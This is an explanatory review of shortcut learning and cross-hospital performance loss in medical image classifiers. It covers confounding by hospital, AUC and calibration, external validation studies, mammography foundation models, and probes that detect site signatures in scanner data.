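# Shortcut learning and cross-hospital failure in medical imaging models, and whether disentangled representations can expose shortcuts

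## Medical image classifiers, hospital data and shortcuts

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks. They learn from many thousands of scans with recorded diagnoses, rather than from written descriptions of disease. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its scores fit the diagnoses. These networks often do well on new scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data but worse on scans from elsewhere. One cause is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it, such as the make of scanner. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and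 Berens (2026) trace such cues to scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, hospital workflows and uneven demographics.

### Training and testing

A network is trained on images paired with labels. A label may come from a biopsy, but in the big public collections of chest X-rays it usually comes from software that extracts it from the radiologist's written report. The network outputs a probability for each scan, and a loss function computes a penalty for the mismatch with the label. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For a scan that shows disease, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gave disease a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times over the training set. The penalty doesn't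 depend on which features of the image the network uses, so the network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers it, even one unrelated to lungs or bones.

Developers hold back some of the data for tuning and testing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a comparison across three American hospital systems, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assigned 70% of patients to a training set, 10% to a tuning set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and 20% to a test set that played no part in training. They split the data by patient because one patient often has several scans. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) analysed a sample of CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection, with 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, about three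 each. If one person's scans were in both the training and test sets, a network could do well on the test by matching that person's ribs or pacemaker to a scan from training.

Splitting by patient keeps the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the two sets still share the same machines, image-processing software and rules for turning reports into labels. Suppose that pneumonia is twice as common on scans from one machine as on scans from another. A random split reproduces that ratio in the test set, so a network that relies on the machine does better on the test set, just as it did in training. Glocker and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on racial disparities, in which random splitting had given the test data all the biases of the training data. This kind of test, on held-out images from the training hospitals, is called an internal test, while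 an external test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

Shortcut learning also differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on any new scan, even one from the same hospital. The tuning set exposes overfitting because performance on it stops improving when memorisation sets in. But its scans come from the same machines and wards as the training scans, so it doesn't expose shortcuts.

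### AUC

Most studies report one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These form six pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan. The diseased scan scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

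AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the share of patients who are ill doesn't change it by itself. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network had an AUC of 0.78 on a test set in which about 3% of hip X-rays showed a fracture, and 0.77 on a random subsample in which half did.

### Shortcuts and confounders

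Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by position. All three rules give the right answers on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, the network did no better than guessing, because it had relied on position.

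That definition ties a shortcut to failure on new data, which is slightly too narrow for medicine. A cue can predict the label in every hospital and still be useless to a doctor because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis. A more practical definition of a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, that is not evidence of the disease, and that the model relies on.

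A confounder is a property of the dataset, whether or not any model exploits it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses the standard definition from causal inference, a common cause of two other variables, written A ← B → C. In multi-hospital imaging, B is the hospital, and the other two variables are the image and the disease. The hospital affects the image because scanners, settings and processing software differ between sites and leave traces in the pixels, known as a site signature. It also affects how common the disease is among its patients, because referral patterns, specialisms and neighbourhood determine who attends. The disease itself also affects the image, and this is the effect the network is meant to learn. Disease and image are therefore linked both directly and through the hospital, and a network trained on the pooled images cannot distinguish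 the two links. Within a single hospital, the link through the hospital disappears because the hospital no longer varies.

A model can raise its AUC substantially by recognizing the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose two hospitals have four patients each, with three pneumonia cases at the first and one at the second. A program ignores the lungs and gives 0.8 to every scan from the first hospital and 0.2 to every scan from the second. There are 16 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. The program orders nine pairs correctly and one wrongly, and ties on six. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.75. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

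A real network can combine the hospital's base rate with genuine signs of disease. If a given finding means the same thing at both hospitals, Bayes' rule in odds form reads:

odds(disease | image) = odds(disease | hospital) × likelihood ratio of the finding

If 30% of patients at one hospital and 3% at the other have pneumonia, an image with a shadow that is five times as common in pneumonia patients as in others should get a score of 0.68 at the first hospital and 0.13 at the second. Training pushes the model towards these scores because they are correct for those two hospitals. At a third hospital, the score may still depend on which of the first two hospitals the image resembles in its processing, although that resemblance doesn't show how likely the third hospital's patients are to have pneumonia.

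Some shortcuts arise without a confounder in this strict sense. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a drain in the chest, and the drain shows on the X-ray, so the causal chain runs from disease to treatment to image. Curators can also create a false association. Castro and colleagues point out that selecting cases based on both the image and the diagnosis, as curators may do for a hand-picked benchmark, links the two in the dataset even if they are not linked that way in the clinic.

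### Differences inside one hospital

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts, because the hospital's images can differ by machine and department. At Mount Sinai in New York, one of the hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied, most chest X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The wards used Konica Minolta portables and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with a different style of text markings. Pneumonia was present on 41.1% of the portable scans from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The machine's manufacturer was therefore correlated with the diagnosis, and the researchers noticed the difference in machines only afterwards, when they reviewed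 images by hand.

Hospital data can also reflect how urgent a case seemed to staff. Badgeley and colleagues recorded hospital process variables for their hip X-rays, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority. These variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image network, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. Staff who suspect a fracture act on that suspicion, for example by ordering the image as a priority, and the hospital's records include those actions.

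Treatment devices are the most worrying case clinically. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) lists chest tubes and the markers of portable X-rays in intensive care as typical spurious features. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a chest X-ray network on a large public dataset. Cases without a chest tube were common among the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) that the network missed. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% of them had a chest tube. The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published figure, but it was 0.94 for cases with a chest tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure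 hid the weaker results for the untreated minority, whose lives may depend on the reading.

The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, since treated cases may also have had larger and more obvious collapses. Better evidence comes from *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which searched two datasets for groups of scans on which a pneumothorax model did badly. In both datasets, the share of scans showing drains in those groups differed from the average, and the researchers suspected that the model was using drains to make the diagnosis. In CheXpert, where drains are not equally common in men and women, the model's performance also differed between the sexes. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the presence of drains.

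### Presence, use and error

Studies of shortcuts can support any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another:

- The image contains the cue.
- The model uses the cue.
- The model's use of the cue causes errors on other patients or at other hospitals.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use for its prediction because of the way it is built. Its early layers, the backbone, compress the image into a list of numbers called the latent representation. The network of Badgeley and colleagues, for example, turned an image of 299 by 299 pixels into 2,048 numbers. A final prediction layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The numbers are not labelled, and information about disease, scanner and sex may be spread across all of them. Informally, a disentangled representation separates these factors, so that one number or group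 of numbers encodes the disease and another the scanner. Müller and Berens describe the simplest version, in which the list is split into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the confounder, and training penalizes any statistical dependence between them. In principle, someone could then check which part the diagnosis uses.

Finding a cue in an ordinary network's latent representation does not show that the network uses it to make predictions. Glocker and colleagues stress that the prediction layer may give the cue no effective weight, because two tasks can share the same numbers and combine them in unrelated ways. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both encoding and use on 230,697 chest X-rays with six pretrained image models, four trained on everyday images,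 one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient characteristic from the latent representation. Then they subtracted the part of the representation that the characteristic predicts linearly, retrained the disease classifier on the rest, and recorded how far its AUC fell. The simple classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the disease classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest fall among 24 characteristics. A characteristic can therefore be strongly encoded even when the disease classifier makes little linear use of it. Because the subtraction is only linear, a more flexible network could still recover sex from what remained, so the result does not show that the models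 ignore sex altogether.

A network can also rely on a shortcut without performing worse at other hospitals. One that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may keep its AUC at every hospital where doctors treat the condition in the usual way. Zech and colleagues say that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical value. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, the same network may miss collapsed lungs.

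### Other reasons for a lower score elsewhere

A network that uses no shortcuts can still do worse at a new hospital. Castro and colleagues sort the possible differences between two datasets into five kinds.

The patients may differ in age, sex, genetics or habits, which changes the anatomy in the images (population shift). The disease may also look different, for example because patients come to this hospital at an earlier stage of it (manifestation shift).

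A disease may be rarer or more common at one hospital than at another (prevalence shift). This does not necessarily change the AUC, but it changes the share of alarms that are correct. If 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, a classifier that correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones raises 270 true alarms and 70 false ones. If only 10 are ill, it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

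The labelling rules may differ (annotation shift). The software that Zech and colleagues built to label the Mount Sinai scans counted a scan as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than those used for the other two datasets. A network can then give similar lungs the same sensible score and be right under one rule but wrong under the other.

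Last, the images may look unlike any the network was trained on (acquisition shift). *RadEdit* (2023), which stress-tests models with edited images, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that change with the scanner or protocol. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise counts scanners and protocols among the common reasons input images change while the relation between image and disease stays the same. A network may rely on the right shadow in the right part of the lung and fail only because the new scanner renders that shadow differently. This failure is easy to confuse with a shortcut, since both stem from the scanner.

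The right fix for a drop in performance depends on its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction that works for a change of scanner will fail if the frequency of the disease changed instead. Performance also need not drop, since, as Zech and colleagues note, a model trained on a whole archive with noisy labels could reasonably do better on an outside test set if a physician had picked clear examples of sick and healthy patients for it.

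## What happens when models are tested at other hospitals

Zech and colleagues say they were the first to test whether deep networks for radiology keep their accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained the same type of network three times, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs on images not used in training.

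| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested at Indiana | Tested on Mount Sinai and NIH pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external AUC in five cases, and the external AUC was significantly lower in three. AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 when the Mount Sinai network was tested at NIH, from 0.750 to 0.695 when the NIH network was tested at Mount Sinai, and from 0.931 to 0.815 when the pooled network was tested at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks showed no significant loss at Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there was 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could have missed a real loss of 0.10.

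The pooled network had the largest fall of the three, from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana, yet 0.815 was the best result any of the networks had there. It scored 0.931 only when the test mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Within Mount Sinai or NIH alone it scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The large fall is therefore better explained by the high score on the mixed test than by poor performance at Indiana.

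### How much of the AUC came from the hospital

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a comparison with a trivial program that scored each X-ray by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, without reading the image. The program's AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861, higher than the trained network's AUC within either hospital.

The counts for the full dataset show why. Mount Sinai and NIH together had 15,868 images with pneumonia, and 14,515 of them, or 91.5%, came from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, only 27,881, or 20.1%, did. Call these shares p and q. The program orders a pair correctly when the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital. Counting ties as half:

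AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.5 + (p − q)/2 = 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 ≈ 0.857

The small difference from 0.861 arises because the test set was a sample with slightly different proportions.

The same counts help explain the AUC of 0.931. About 73% of all pairs match a diseased Mount Sinai image with a healthy NIH image. Given its AUCs within each hospital, the network must have ordered roughly 98% or more of these mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone must have ordered about 90% of them correctly, although it had never seen an NIH image and so could not have learned that NIH images are usually healthy. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker. A high pooled AUC therefore does not prove that a network used a shortcut, and some of the 0.931 probably did not depend on one.

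A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The identifying information was spread across much of the image. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark left or right. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images.

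### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

Although a network can recognise the hospital, the pneumonia network may not have used that information. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The team trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from Indiana. The third column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each cohort, and the last two show the measured results.

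| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network performed equally well on internal and Indiana data. As the rates diverged in either direction, the internal AUC rose and became significantly higher than the Indiana AUC. The internal gain came from using the hospital as a cue for disease. The evidence for this is much stronger than in the ordinary comparisons, because the researchers changed the confounder themselves while keeping cohort size and the overall disease rate fixed.

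The networks may also have become worse at Indiana, but this is less certain. The AUC there was 0.732 (confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819) for the balanced cohort and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) for the most extreme one, so the intervals overlap. The published tests compare each network's internal AUC with its external AUC, and don't test whether the Indiana results differ from one another.

### How common losses are

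Radiology algorithms usually perform worse at outside hospitals, though many of the losses are small. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021, with 86 algorithms that had both an internal and an external result. Of the 86, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). According to AuntMinnie's trade report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, the performance of 46.5% of the algorithms changed little, 3.5% gained between 0.05 and 0.10, and about 1% gained more.

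If external testing made no real difference, random variation would lower the score in about half of the studies. The observed 81% is well above that, and losses of 0.05 or more outnumbered gains of that size by about ten to one. The exact percentages are less reliable than this overall pattern because the external datasets were usually smaller, which makes their results noisier. The Radiological Society of North America's summary of the review also lists possible publication bias as a limitation. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results into one average because the studies covered different body parts, diseases and performance measures.

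The review also looked for study characteristics associated with a larger loss and found none. Shortcuts may well have caused some of the 70 losses, but the review cannot identify which.

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), reports a milder result from far fewer studies. Its search for CT and MRI studies published from 2022 to June 2025 yielded only six. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies reported AUCs. One row of the results table pairs MRI of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, with a diagnosis of prostate cancer, which must be a mistake. In one of the studies, a network for neck fractures detected 85% of fractures internally and 86% in an older group of trauma patients, but the share of unbroken necks that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%,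 a drop that an AUC can miss.

Reviews of specific diseases also find lower performance on external data. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, the pooled AUC was 0.93 across 15 studies with internal validation and 0.90 across eight with external validation. The two pools contained different models, so the 0.03 gap also reflects differences between the studies. There is little sign that the problem is shrinking over time. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs tended to fall, but the comparison included only 16 external results and many of the models were simpler than deep networks.

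### Foundation models and mammograms

Foundation models are trained on a large and varied image collection and then used for many tasks, so they might transfer better to other hospitals. Developers often freeze the model's weights and train only a small linear classifier on its outputs. Several groups have tried this on mammograms, which have enough public datasets from different countries for a fairly broad test.

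*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models on nine public datasets and one from a hospital in Lebanon, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With MammoCLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms, classifiers that sorted images into healthy, benign and malignant averaged 0.73 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.32 on the others. With DINOv2, pretrained on everyday images, the scores were 0.62 and 0.32. Pretraining on mammograms therefore improved the average score on the classifiers' own dataset but not on the others.

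Part of the fall from 0.73 to 0.32 comes from the mix of diagnoses in the datasets rather than from the images. The Iraqi dataset contained no benign cases, so a classifier trained on it could not have learned to recognise them, and the Lebanese dataset had only two malignant scans. Breast density, which more of the datasets recorded, gives a fairer comparison, and on that task the MammoCLIP score fell from 0.53 to 0.42.

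Germani and colleagues also trained classifiers on all ten datasets together, which raised the average scores to 0.65 for diagnosis and 0.59 for density. The increase isn't evidence of better transfer to a new hospital because, as a referee pointed out in the published reviews, every dataset had contributed training data, so no external test remained.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 15 foundation models on 15 datasets from 12 countries or regions. For each task, they trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The average external AUC was 0.092 lower than the internal AUC for both breast density and BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer, but 0.017 higher for cancer.

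That small gain doesn't mean that cancer detection transfers better than density. The cancer classifiers were trained on an Australian dataset, and the external datasets defined cancer differently. In the Vietnamese one, Nguyen and colleagues counted the most suspicious BI-RADS grade as cancer and the two least suspicious grades as healthy, which removes the hard cases in between. Some other collections contained far more cancers than a screening programme would see. The average external result therefore depends on the difficulty of each dataset as well as the quality of the model. The best external AUC for cancer was only 0.718, so the classifiers did not perform well in either setting.

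Pretraining on more mammograms didn't reliably help. DINOv3, another model pretrained on everyday images, had external AUCs of 0.635 for BI-RADS and 0.677 for cancer. After further pretraining on a large American mammogram collection, its AUCs fell to 0.601 and 0.626. The strongest models had learned from mammograms paired with text, either real radiology reports or reports generated from patient records. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the internal features of five models, including the two best, and found that images still grouped by dataset. A model can therefore do comparatively well on external data even when its features still reflect where the images came from.

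Adding training data from other sources can even make a model worse. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a linear classifier on frozen MammoCLIP features. It was first trained on exams from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, where only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious, and reached an AUC of 0.737 on held-out exams from the programme. The team then added abnormal cases, but no normal ones, from a Chinese dataset and an American collection of scanned films to the training data. The AUC on the same Canadian test set fell to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, 0.640 with the American ones and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the classifier had caught 66% of suspicious images before the additions and caught between 53% and 55% after them.

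A shortcut is the likely explanation. Every outside image in the training set was abnormal, so the classifier could label these images correctly just by recognising that they came from outside. A classifier trained on the features to identify the source dataset had an AUC of 0.9998, even though all images were preprocessed identically. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease.

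One of their results doesn't fit the shortcut explanation well. They also tested the classifiers on mixed sets, in which all normal exams were Canadian and the abnormal ones came from both Canada and the outside datasets. A classifier that relied on an image's source should do very well on these sets, because it would score almost every outside abnormal image higher than every Canadian normal one. But the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. Unless outside images made up a small part of the abnormal cases, the shortcut explanation is incomplete. The cause of the well-established drop in performance on Canadian exams remains uncertain.

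### Models that kept their performance

Some models perform as well, or nearly as well, at other hospitals. The review by Suleman and colleagues includes a network that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and healthy lungs on CT with an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. Another network, which classified bone metastases, had an accuracy of 92.3% internally and 91.1% externally. This second network was trained on data from several hospitals, which may have helped, though six studies are too few to establish that.

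External results can also be better than internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes a deep learning system whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests that a difference in how often lesions turned malignant may explain the rise. In two other eye studies, the AUC barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-imaging model whose accuracy was 96.4% on a research dataset and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

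Such gains need checking as much as losses do. In the review by Yu and colleagues, one algorithm improved on its external data, a public set of breast ultrasound images. *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, by Pearson, reports that the reviewers attributed this improvement to very straightforward examples in that set. Another possible cause is overlap between supposedly separate datasets. Nguyen and colleagues found that half of a well-known mammogram collection overlapped with a dataset they were already using, so they left that half out.

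### Losses without a shortcut

Differences in patients, labels or image appearance can lower a model's score without any shortcut, and one small experiment shows how large the effect of image appearance alone might be. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 chest X-rays from healthy ones. They used 300 images, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital, and half of the patients had COVID-19. Because the hospital and machine model were the same for every image, neither could predict the label, so training would not have led the network to treat either as a sign of disease.

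The team then tested it on four sets of 94 images, again half COVID-19 and labelled by the same criteria. The AUC was 0.098 lower on images from the same model of Fujifilm machine at a second hospital. It dropped by another 0.091 on images from that hospital's Carestream machine, which processes images differently, and by a further 0.146 on images from its General Electric machine, leaving the network at chance. The General Electric machine also converts X-ray exposure into pixel values with a linear response function, while Fujifilm and Carestream machines use a logarithmic one.

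A network can therefore fail completely on a new machine without having used the machine as a shortcut. This network more likely failed because the signs it had learned looked different on the new machine. The evidence is limited because the test sets were small, the patients differed between machines, and the network could still have used some other cue within the first hospital, as audits found other COVID-19 models had done. But a researcher who saw only that performance fell from good to no better than guessing could easily have blamed a scanner shortcut, which the training data ruled out.

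The study offers no simple fix. The team also trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images, half from each hospital. When they replaced about a third of those images with General Electric ones, the resulting network's AUC at the first hospital was 0.052 lower. Its heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced its answer, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

### What a good external score can hide

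A network can rely heavily on recognizing which hospital an image came from and still have a normal AUC at a new hospital. In Zech and colleagues' data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A network might learn to multiply a patient's odds by 43 whenever an image looks like Mount Sinai's. If every image at a third hospital looks like that, the network multiplies all the odds there by 43. The patients' ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, but healthy patients may get scores that are far too high. The AUC falls only if the new hospital's images vary in how much they resemble Mount Sinai's, or if the network learned less about lungs because the hospital was such an easy cue.

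A tester has to look at the scores themselves to catch this. One measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and observed risks rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, and 10.4 for the network trained on NIH images and tested on Mount Sinai images. Predicted risks can therefore be very wrong even when the AUC is around 0.7. The mismatch doesn't show that the networks used a hospital shortcut, because each was trained on images from only one hospital.

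Testing at more hospitals won't expose a cue that is present at all of them, such as a chest drain, unless someone tests the model separately on patients with and without the cue. Zech and colleagues give portable scanners as a second example, because the patients who need them are more likely to have pneumonia.

Measured performance also depends on which outside hospital is used for testing. Zech and colleagues cite a study of a network for eye disease whose AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. In their own study, the NIH network showed no significant loss at Indiana but a clear loss at Mount Sinai.

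## How images and model features reveal the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify hospitals from chest X-rays, and it was rarely wrong. It relied on the site signature, which takes different forms in X-rays, MRI scans and tissue slides. Later studies found information about the hospital in the features of models that nobody had trained to identify hospitals.

### Where the signature comes from

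The most visible trace of the hospital on an X-ray is the metal side marker. Exposure leaves subtler traces, since the voltage of the X-ray tube affects the contrast between bone and soft tissue, and a lower dose makes the image grainier. The detector determines pixel size and sharpness, and the manufacturer's software then converts the detector's readings into grey levels. This conversion differs between manufacturers, as in the Spanish COVID-19 experiment, and affects every pixel, so cropping out the marker doesn't remove this trace of the hospital.

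An MRI scanner measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field. A stronger field increases the signal relative to the noise and changes the contrast between tissues. The sequence of radio pulses and pauses determines how bright grey matter, white matter and fluid appear relative to one another. Reconstruction software then turns the signals into an image, and its filters affect sharpness and noise. Ordinary MRI brightness values have no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two scanners.

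A pathology image is a magnified photograph of a slice of tissue. A laboratory preserves (fixes) the tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then digitises the slide. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists staining, fixation, section thickness, scanner and imaging settings among the differences between institutions.

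The public dataset PLISM helps separate the effects of stain and scanner. It contains neighbouring sections of the same 46 tissue types, stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 versions of nearly the same image. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to test seven pathology models. Each model had to match a small tile from one version to the same spot in another version, by comparing its features with those of 256 candidates. The models succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner differed and in 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. Staining may therefore have the larger effect, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because differently stained sections don't contain exactly the same cells.

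Even in real hospital data, features that seem to identify a hospital may mostly reflect its scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the features that the model Phikon-v2 produced for lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their images formed a single cloud of points. The other two each used a different scanner, and each had its own cloud.

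### How a probe works

A probe tests whether a model's features contain a given piece of information, such as which hospital an image came from. The researcher runs each image through the model with its weights frozen, records the resulting features as a list of numbers, and trains a simple classifier to predict the hospital from them. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each hospital and picks the hospital with the largest sum. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on images of people it wasn't trained on.

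A high probe score shows that the features predict the site, but not why. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, distinguishes three explanations. Pretraining may have taught the model to represent the site, the architecture may preserve site information even with random weights, or the site may already be plain in the raw image. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the image itself helps to tell these apart. The probe also needs checking, because a sufficiently flexible one can learn labels that the model doesn't represent in any useful way, as Hewitt and Liang showed for language models (cited in Rahbar).

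Raw accuracy is hard to compare between a task with six possible answers and one with two, so Rahbar corrects it for chance:

score = max(0, (b − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

Here K is the number of categories and b is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. Age is a number rather than a category, so Rahbar reports R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

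### Brain scans and the untrained model

Rahbar's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It uses ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans from autism research, and the main analysis covers 546 people at six sites. Rahbar probed three networks with the same architecture. One was trained on about 41,000 British brain scans, another was trained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Rahbar then repeated the analysis on scans from six other sites. The table gives the site scores at each network's last stage.

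| Input to the probe | First six sites | Six other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-pretrained model | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| CT-pretrained model | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained model | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Raw image, 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 | – |

The untrained network did as well as the pretrained ones, so pretraining did not create the site signal. Untrained networks with two other architectures also scored above 0.9. Even the raw image predicted the site with a score of 0.95 after Rahbar shrank it to 1,728 values, each covering a cube of the head about 14 mm wide. That is too coarse to show much anatomy, and the same image predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 and age with an R² of 0.07. The raw-image test used 331 people and one random split of the data. Rahbar estimates that a different split can change a site score by 0.03 to 0.05, so the small differences between rows mean little.

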